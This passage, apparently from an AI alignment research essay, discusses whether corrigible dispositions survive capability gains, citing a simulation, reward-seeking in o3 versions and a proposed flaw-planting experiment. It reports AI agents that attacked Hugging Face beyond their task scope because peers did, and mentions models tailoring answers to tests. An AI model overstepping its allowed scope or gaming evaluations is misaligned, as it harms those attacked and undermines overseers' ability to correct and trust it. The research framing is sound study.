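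The results apply only loosely to a single AI with human overseers. Chassang assumes that humans have lost all control and that farms can read each other's constitutions. It would also be strange for an overseer to trust the pragmatic approach, because in the theoretical version an outnumbered pragmatic farm keeps all its beer, just as a selfish one does. The same model runs every farm from beginning to end, so the simulation doesn't test what happens to a basin when its members become more capable.

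Chassang still sees a resemblance to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. There is no sign that those agents copied themselves, but ideas spread among them through a shared message board. Later agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how their task was scored. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because its peers were doing it. Another called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and refused. Its refusal did not stop the others, and it had no trade to withhold from them.

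### One disposition through a large gain in capability

Testing whether a basin survives a capability gain would require following the same disposition in the same model as it became much more capable. The four versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied come closest to this. All four belong to one course of training, so differences between them don't come from a new design or a new company policy, and the study measured what the model acted on rather than how good it looked. But it tracked reward-seeking, in a model that nobody had yet tried to align.

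Comparisons between released models cover larger gains in capability but are harder to interpret. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on the beneficial traits they measured rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, although corrigibility remained one of the weaker traits. But each model went through its own alignment training, so the rising scores could mean either that good dispositions survive gains in capability or that OpenAI got better at restoring them each time.

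The repairs that Chen and colleagues obtained from AI agents leave the same question open, because they too were corrections from outside.

A better experiment would start with a model already trained to accept correction. Researchers would give copies of it hidden flaws of different sizes, as in the table comparing misalignment at the start and end of the month. Only some copies could report their flaws and have people act on the reports. Measuring the flaws with invented documents instead of direct questions would make it harder for the model to tailor its answers to the test. If small flaws shrank and large ones grew in the copies that could report them, the researchers would have found both a basin of attraction and its edge. They could then give the model extensive capability training and repeat the procedure to see whether the edge had moved.
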